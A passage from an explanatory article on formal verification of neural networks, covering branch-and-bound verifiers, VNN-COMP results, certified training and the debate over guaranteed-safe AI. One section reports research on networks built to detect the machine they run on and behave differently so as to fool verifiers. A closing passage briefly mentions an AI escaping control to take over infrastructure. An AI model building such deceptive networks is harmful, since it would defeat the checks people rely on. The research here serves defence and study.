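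Graphics processors account for much of that speed. The solver's operations are almost the same as those for running and training a network, so it can use the same software. It can also process all the units of a layer together, and hundreds of subproblems at once. On Deep, the search with the proximal solver visited about 21 times as many subproblems as the search with Gurobi because its bounds were looser. However, each subproblem took roughly an eightieth of the time.

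But the bounds can't be too loose. When the search used only CROWN and a similar fast method, it timed out on 66% of the Base specifications and 84% of the Wide ones.

### BaDNB

BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound) is the full verifier built around the proximal solver. It chooses splits with FSB and runs the solver for longer when tighter bounds are expected to help more than further splits. It computes the intermediate bounds only once, at the start. Recomputing them after every split had helped a lot in the aircraft experiment, but BaDNB computes the final bound so quickly that the recomputation would take up too much of the running time. On Deep, skipping it raised the average number of subproblems from 490 to 534 but cut the time from 18 seconds to 11.

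The table gives average times on OVAL, with timeouts in brackets and the same one-hour limit as before.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed integer solver | 2,582 s (57%) | 1,703 s (38%) | 1,831 s (25%) |
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,352 s (25%) | 1,237 s (17%) | 783 s (7%) |
| ERAN | 806 s (5%) | 632 s (9%) | 546 s (0%) |
| BaBSR with the proximal solver | 809 s (20%) | 499 s (10%) | 207 s (3%) |
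| BaDNB | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |

BaDNB was about 75 times faster than the group's Gurobi-based verifier on Deep, but only about four times faster on Base. ERAN was slower than BaDNB on average but timed out on slightly fewer Base specifications.

These ratios reflect differences in hardware as well as better algorithms. BaDNB ran on one Nvidia Titan Xp graphics processor, while Gurobi ran on six processor cores and ERAN on fourteen.

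De Palma and colleagues also tried two larger CIFAR-10 networks, on which the verifier had to rule out every wrong label instead of just one. On the network with 16,643 ReLUs, BaDNB timed out on 4.88% of specifications. On the one with 49,411, it timed out on 8 of 56 specifications (14.29%), while the Gurobi-based verifier timed out on 20. VeriNet, the best outside tool in this comparison, failed on 19, but its results came from a competition with a five-minute limit, and it might have solved some of those with more time. De Palma's team counted each of those failures as a full hour, so VeriNet's average time isn't comparable with BaDNB's.

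### Beyond the triangle

These solvers can't produce a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation allows, however long they run. Researchers call this limit the "convex barrier". The triangle relaxation uses only a unit's total input, but Ross Anderson and colleagues found a tighter relaxation that also uses the separate inputs that make up the total.

The toy network's first ReLU, $a=\max(x_1+x_2,0)$, shows the difference. At the input (2, −2) the sum is zero, so the true output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows any value up to 2. Since $x_1$ is at most 2, $a$ is at most $x_2+2$. Adding this constraint forces $a$ to be 0 at that point.

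In general, there is one such constraint for every subset $I$ of a unit's inputs:

$$x\le\sum_{i\in I}w_i\bigl(x_i-L_i(1-z)\bigr)+z\Bigl(b+\sum_{i\notin I}w_iU_i\Bigr).$$

Here $w_i$ and $b$ are the unit's weights and constant, $L_i$ and $U_i$ are the values of input $i$ that make $w_ix_i$ smallest and largest, and $z$ is the on/off variable, relaxed to lie between 0 and 1. A unit with 100 inputs has $2^{100}$ subsets of inputs, so there are far too many constraints to write down.

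The group's 2021 conference paper "Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets" keeps only a few of these constraints. The solver starts with the triangle's constraints and improves the bound for a while. It then adds the constraint that its current solution violates most, and continues. Finding that constraint is easy despite the enormous number of candidates, because the solver can decide separately for each input whether to include it in the constraint's subset. In the main experiment, no unit had more than seven of the extra constraints.

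*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021), the longer journal version, compares the method with Gurobi on a CIFAR-10 network trained without any attempt at robustness. Gurobi used one extra constraint per unit, since solving the program repeatedly would have taken too long. The active-set method produced better bounds on average in about a twentieth of the time. It also outperformed Gurobi when run on a CPU, so the GPU doesn't explain the whole difference.

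The authors also tested the simple solver that initializes the active-set method and uses only the triangle's constraints. Given the same running time, it gave slightly better bounds on average than the 2020 paper's proximal solver for Lagrangian decomposition.

Tighter bounds take longer to compute, so on an easy specification it may be faster to use a loose bound and make a few extra splits. The method in the journal version therefore estimates how much smaller the rest of the search would be with the tighter bounds, and switches to them only if the reduction outweighs the extra work. The journal version also adds a second solver that takes all the constraints into account and whose memory use does not grow as it runs.

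### The competition and the tools that lead it

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers at VNN-COMP, an annual competition with common file formats and hardware of equal cost. The first edition included the OVAL benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, 24 of them in the main track.

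α,β-CROWN won in 2026 with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems. Vibecheck came a close second with 2,278.6 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

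The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Other benchmarks included object detectors, controllers for physical systems and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. But parameter counts don't reliably indicate difficulty. An image generator with up to 68 million parameters had only five inputs that could vary, while the transformers in the benchmark for ordinary image classification had fewer than 80,000 parameters. Many of the problems were also fairly easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then an incomplete verifier, solved 1,551 of them without branch and bound.

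Robust image classifiers are still harder to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness specifications for six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per specification. It timed out on 5% overall and on 14% for the worst network.

The winning tools draw more on the group's framework than on its Lagrangian solver. Ladner and colleagues observe that the best performers all combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN's developers cite the 2018 paper by Bunel, Kumar and colleagues for branch and bound and use FSB to choose splits, but they compute bounds with an improved version of CROWN. The α part tunes the slopes of CROWN's lines by gradient ascent, and the β part adds multipliers for the splits made so far. This makes the bounds much tighter than those of plain CROWN, which had done badly in BaBSR. Since every CROWN bound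 corresponds to some $\rho$, tuning the slopes is another way of searching for a good $\rho$, as the Lagrangian solver does.

Adding constraints to tighten the bound has also remained useful. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer part of α,β-CROWN that learns constraints from the search. Suppose the verifier has discarded a subproblem in which units 1 and 3 are both off. No counterexample can have both off, so the verifier adds $z_1+z_3\ge1$ to every other subproblem. This resembles the conflict analysis in Reluplex and Planet. An earlier version took its extra constraints from a mixed integer solver, which often ran out of time on large networks before finding any. The newer method works on networks with millions of parameters.

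Rudy Bunel and Alessandro De Palma, who led most of the group's verification papers, worked with Kumar again after he left Oxford, on a 2024 paper about training networks to be verifiable. Kaulen used that paper's method to train his six classifiers.

### When rounding breaks a proof

All these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision, $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ gives 1. The verifier's arithmetic is rounded too, so a lower bound it computes as slightly positive may be negative in exact arithmetic.

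Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point error in verifiers. For an existing network, they found inputs that violated robustness claims a complete verifier had "proved". They also constructed a network that made an incomplete verifier give wrong answers. They proposed that verifiers model rounding exactly or conservatively, for example by always rounding lower bounds down.

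That may not be enough. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still be wrong about the output of the deployed network. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations on the machine where they run and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Because they designed these networks to deceive, the result doesn't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. If a property holds by a wide margin, as in the toy network, a rounding error in the last few digits is unlikely to matter. But people using a verifier can't assume a wide margin when someone else has supplied the network.

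VNN-COMP tightened its rules on rounding in 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only approximately, so one tool could "prove" a property that another "disproved", and both could count as correct. Now a counterexample overrides a proof only if the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment and the counterexample meets the specification exactly.

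Ordinary bugs are a separate risk, and two of the benchmarks test for them. One contains hidden counterexamples that are hard to find, and the other contains 3-SAT problems whose answers the organisers know. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

Proof certificates would guard against such mistakes. The verifier outputs a proof, and a much simpler program checks it. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues also proved that their checker is sound. VNN-COMP's organisers hope eventually to require certificates for every property a tool claims to have proved. However, a certificate can't reveal a difference between the network the verifier analysed and the program that actually runs.

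To close that gap, researchers can verify the program itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 test problems written in C for this purpose. The largest network among them has 170,000 parameters, while VGGNet16 has more than 800 times as many.

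## Verified training, other specifications and the limits of a proof

A faster verifier is of limited help when the network is hard to verify, as most are unless trained to be verifiable. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 88.67% of test images correctly, and 72.41% under a strong attack with a perturbation radius of 2/255. But when they ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten images, it verified none of them within 1,000 seconds each, even though the network may well have been robust on most of them.

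Kumar and his colleagues therefore also worked on the training, so that the finished network would be easier to verify.

### Putting bounds into the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Let $z_i$ be the margin by which the correct label outscores the wrong label $i$. The usual loss for classifiers is

$$L=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_i e^{-z_i}\Bigr),$$

which is close to zero when every margin is large. For robustness, the loss should be small at the worst input in the box around each image. Finding that input exactly is as hard as verification, so it is far too slow to do at every training step. Two cheaper quantities bracket the worst-case loss:

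$$L_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;\max_{x'\in C}L(x')\;\le\;L_{\text{ver}}.$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss at the worst input that an attack finds. $L_{\text{ver}}$ replaces each margin in the formula with a lower bound computed by interval arithmetic. The bounds depend on the weights through simple arithmetic, so gradient descent can tighten them just as it improves predictions.

Training on $L_{\text{adv}}$ alone produces accurate networks that are hard to verify, while training on $L_{\text{ver}}$ alone produces networks that are easy to verify but much less accurate, because they have to limit the width of very loose intervals. In practice, tighter relaxations tend to train worse networks than intervals do. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the less smooth loss that tighter relaxations produce.

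De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, kept the attack and used the intervals only for a penalty. Once training is past its warm-up phase, their method, IBP-R, minimises

$$\max_{x'\in C_+}L(x')\;+\;\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_j\max(-l_j,0)\,\max(u_j,0)\;+\;\lambda\|\theta\|_1.$$

The method approximates the maximum with an attack over $C_+$, a box at least 1.6 times as wide as the one the verifier will later check. The second term adds up the areas of the triangles in the triangle relaxation. A ReLU whose input ranges from −4 to 4, as in the toy network, contributes an area of 8, and an unambiguous ReLU contributes nothing. So training leaves branch and bound with fewer ambiguous ReLUs to split and tighter bounds on the rest. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. If the attack succeeds on an image, the method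 drops the area penalty for that image, because there is no point in tightening a bound for a false property.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, then tried something simpler, a weighted average of the two losses:

$$L_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{ver}}.$$

This version is called MTL-IBP. A similar method, CC-IBP, averages the margins instead and then computes the loss. Both are "expressive", meaning that changing a single number, α, moves the loss continuously from purely attack-based to purely bound-based.

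The toy network shows the effect of α. Suppose $g=y+5$ is the margin between two labels. Its true minimum is 1, which an attack can find, while interval arithmetic proves only $g\ge-3$. Then $L_{\text{adv}}$ is 0.31 and $L_{\text{ver}}$ is 3.05. With α = 0.01 the combined loss is 0.34 and the loose bound has little influence, but with α = 0.5 the loss is 1.68 and most of it comes from the bound.

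The best values of α for MTL-IBP were between 0.001 and 0.01 for a radius of 2/255, and around 0.5 for 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective. De Palma and colleagues found that a loss closer to the true worst case often did not train a better network, contrary to what earlier researchers had assumed.

### How much accuracy a proof costs

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Verified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that no allowed change makes the classification wrong.

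| Training method | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.67% | about 0% |
| Interval loss alone | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| IBP-R | 78.19% | 61.97% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 63.24% |
| CC-IBP | 80.09% | 63.78% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |

The last two methods are more recent, and in both the new network learns from a "teacher" network that has had adversarial training. De Palma's CC-DIST trains the new network to copy the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains it to give attacked images the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the clean versions, and adds the interval loss.

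AD-CERT's 65.08% was the highest verified accuracy at this radius in its paper's comparison. It may not be the record, since *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) also reports gains. Still, progress since 2023 has been slow. When other researchers retuned MTL-IBP, it reached 64.41%, less than a percentage point behind AD-CERT. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that tunes every method with the same care, found that much of the advantage claimed for newer methods disappeared. De Palma and colleagues chose their settings using the same images on which they reported results. They say this is standard practice in the area, but it makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

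Training a network to be verifiable still reduces its accuracy substantially. AD-CERT's network is about nine points less accurate than its teacher. At a radius of 8/255 the gap is almost twenty points, and verified accuracy is only 35.84%. SortNet, a specialised architecture that doesn't use ReLUs, reaches 40.39% at that radius. On a version of the ImageNet photo collection shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, the best network in the 2023 paper had a verified accuracy of 13.30% at a radius of just 1/255.

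### When the specification is about probabilities

Some networks are random by design. A Bayesian neural network draws its weights from a probability distribution, and a Monte Carlo dropout network switches off random units each time it runs. Both average over many runs, partly to produce better confidence estimates. A useful specification for such a network might be that it doesn't give high-confidence predictions for images unlike any it was trained on.

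*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021, with Kumar as last author) presents a way to verify such properties. In one of its specifications, an unfamiliar image is altered by random noise whose exact distribution is unknown. The verifier must prove that, for every noise distribution in a given set, the average probability the network assigns to each label stays below a threshold.

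The method generalises the dual from the previous section, which applied a multiplier to any difference between two copies of a hidden value. Here, the probability distribution a layer produces has to agree with the one the next layer receives. This gives one equation, and so one multiplier, for every value the layer could output. The multipliers therefore form a function $\lambda(x)$ instead of a list of numbers, hence the name "functional multipliers".

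As before, any choice of Lagrange multipliers gives a valid bound, here on how badly the network could violate the specification. If the bound is zero or less, the specification holds. For each hidden layer, the worst distribution puts all its weight on one point, so the verifier can search over points instead of distributions, which is easier.

A small example adapted from the paper shows why a function helps. A random layer outputs a number $X$ between 0 and 1, with density proportional to $e^{-(x-1)^2/2}$, and the task is to bound the average of $e^{-X}$ from above. For any $\lambda$,

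$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-X}]\;\le\;\max_{0\le x\le1}\bigl(e^{-x}-\lambda(x)\bigr)+\mathbb{E}[\lambda(X)].$$

With $\lambda=0$ the bound is 1, which ignores the randomness altogether. The best straight line gives 0.66. The curve $\lambda(x)=e^{-x}$ gives 0.61, which is exactly right. (The paper prints 0.37 for the straight line, but that can't be an upper bound on 0.61. The slip comes from taking the average of $X$ to be 1, when cutting the distribution off at 1 brings the average down to about 0.54.)

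For specifications about averages, the best possible function always gives the exact answer, but finding it is as hard as the original problem. In practice, the verifier searches a simpler family of functions instead.

In one experiment, Berrada and colleagues tested a dropout network trained on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 images as the unfamiliar ones. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that the network is more confident about a random familiar image than about a random unfamiliar one. Earlier methods could guarantee only that the AUC was at least 0%, and theirs raised the guarantee to 29%. That is real progress on a network that wasn't trained to be verifiable. The true AUC may be much higher than 29%, but random guessing would score 50%, so the proof doesn't establish that the detector beats guessing.

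The method did better on a Bayesian network for handwritten digits, where it raised the share of images with proven robustness from 60.2% to 74.6%.

### Equations and exact tasks

In science and engineering, the right answer sometimes has a precise definition, such as the solution of a differential equation. A physics-informed neural network approximates this solution. Its training penalises the residual, the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation, at a sample of points. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a small residual at finitely many points does not certify the solution. For example, a residual of $\sin(10\pi t)$ is zero at $t=0, 0.1, 0.2$ and so on up to 1, but it reaches 1 in between.

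*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023), another of Kumar's collaborations, addresses this by bounding the residual over the entire domain. The specification has the same form as before. The inputs are all the points in a region of space and time, and the property is that the residual stays below a tolerance. Verification is harder here because the residual contains derivatives of the network, which the verifier has to bound as well as the output.

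A calculation by hand shows what such a certificate provides. Take the equation $u'=-u$ with $u(0)=1$, and suppose that a network has learned $\hat u(t)=1-t+t^2/2$ for times from 0 to 1. The residual is

$$\hat u'(t)+\hat u(t)=\frac{t^2}{2},$$

so it is never more than 0.5 anywhere in the interval. This bounds the departure from the equation, and a further argument is needed to bound the error in the solution. This equation is stable, meaning that errors die away over time, and a residual of at most 0.5 implies an error of at most $0.5(1-e^{-1})\approx0.32$. The actual error at $t=1$ is about 0.13. For an unstable equation, the same residual could allow a far larger error.

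*Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (2024) chose a task where the specification is the whole job. Compressed sensing means recovering a list of numbers $x$ from a shorter list of measurements $y$. This is normally impossible, but it can work when $x$ is sparse, which means that most of its entries are zero. The verifier has to prove that

$$\text{NN}(y)=x\quad\text{for every sparse }x.$$

In a miniature version, $x$ has three entries, at most one of which is non-zero, and none is negative. The two measurements are $y_1=x_1+x_3$ and $y_2=x_2+x_3$. With $h=\max(y_1-y_2,0)$, a ReLU network can recover everything:

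$$x_1=h,\qquad x_2=y_2-y_1+h,\qquad x_3=y_1-h.$$

If $x=(5,0,0)$, the measurements are (5, 0), so $h=5$ and the network outputs (5, 0, 0). If $x=(0,0,2)$, the measurements are (2, 2), so $h=0$ and the output is (0, 0, 2). Checking the three possible positions of the non-zero entry proves the network correct on every allowed input. Longer lists with more non-zero entries have far more combinations of positions, so proving correctness for them requires an automatic verifier.

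The training used a variant of adversarial training and adapted De Palma's 2022 techniques to make the networks easier to verify. Classical algorithms for compressed sensing also come with proofs, but the networks can be sized to match the difficulty of a particular problem and can handle cases where the classical algorithms have no guarantee. One such case combines ordinary measurements with "binarized" ones, which record a single bit each.

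### What one robustness proof covers

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Suppose a verifier has proved a network robust around one photo of a horse, with ε = 2/255. Each colour value can then move up or down by as much as two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Even counting only whole steps, that allows up to $5^{3072}$ (more than $10^{2147}$) different images, and the network classifies all of them as a horse.

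But the proof covers no other images. Shifting the photo sideways by one pixel changes many of the values by more than two steps, so the shifted photo is outside the set, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Changing the lighting or taking a second photo of the same horse also produces an image outside the set. Researchers can write specifications for some of these changes, but each needs its own proof.

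Verified accuracy doesn't remove this limit. A figure of 65% means that the verifier succeeded on 65% of a particular set of test images. For new images of the same type, it is a statistical estimate, like ordinary accuracy. When a deployed network receives a new photo, someone can run the verifier again, but if the correct label is unknown, the verifier can prove only that the classification is stable, not that it is correct.

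The specification may also fail to capture what people care about. For a self-driving car, the important property is something like "the car doesn't hit pedestrians", and nobody knows how to describe every image that contains a pedestrian as a set of pixel values. Small changes in brightness are easy to describe, which is a large part of why researchers study them. Compressed sensing doesn't have this problem, because anyone who accepts the definition of the task accepts the proof. Physics-informed networks are in between, because the equation is exact but a proof can't show that the equation describes the real bridge or fluid.

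### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want formal guarantees for much more powerful AI systems. In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Such a proof would cover situations that nobody had thought to test. ARIA, a British research agency, funds work on this approach. In a note in its *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple observes that the major AI labs' own safety methods don't aim for anything like a proof.

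Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) compares the proposal with the models that structural engineers use to calculate forces in buildings and bridges. Engineers use these models to estimate tolerances, while Dalrymple and colleagues hope for very strong proofs about what an AI system will do in the world. Such a proof holds only "relative to the world model", so a system with a flawless proof can still cause harm if the model leaves out something important. This is already a concern for a bridge, and it is a much bigger one for a system that deals with people, since the model would have to include how they respond.

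Supporters answer that people should design systems whose safety can be formally verified, rather than try to verify whatever systems already exist. One commenter in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes this case but admits that the transition would be very challenging. Omohundro, a prominent advocate of provably safe systems, wants designs in which a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break specified safety criteria, such as keeping a cryptographic key secret. He expects AI to make such proofs fast and cheap.

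Verified training raised networks' provable robustness from almost zero to about 65%, which offers some support for designing systems to be verifiable. But it can also greatly reduce accuracy, even for a simple property of small images. These results provide little evidence about world models, because a robustness specification barely needs one.

Kumar's work aims to prove what the function defined by a network's weights does on a given set of inputs. Dalrymple's proposal also needs claims about the world. Other projects try to prove things about the ordinary software around a network, where specifications are easier to write. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of these, Keystone, which is building software for running large language models with machine-checked proofs that the software works correctly. One concern is that customers' queries might not be kept separate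 when they share a graphics processor. A proof of separation would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the model's answers were true or harmless.

People with quite different views of AI risk support this third kind of proof. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and expects AI coding agents to make it practical on a larger scale. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* notes that secure infrastructure is a public good whatever one thinks of AI, and adds that a well-defended power grid might make it harder for an AI system that had escaped its developers' control to take over.

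AI can speed up this work without anyone having to trust it, because a simple program can check each proof regardless of who or what wrote it. But if an AI system writes a specification that leaves out an important requirement, the program will accept a correct proof of the wrong property, so a person still has to read the specification and decide whether it is the right one.
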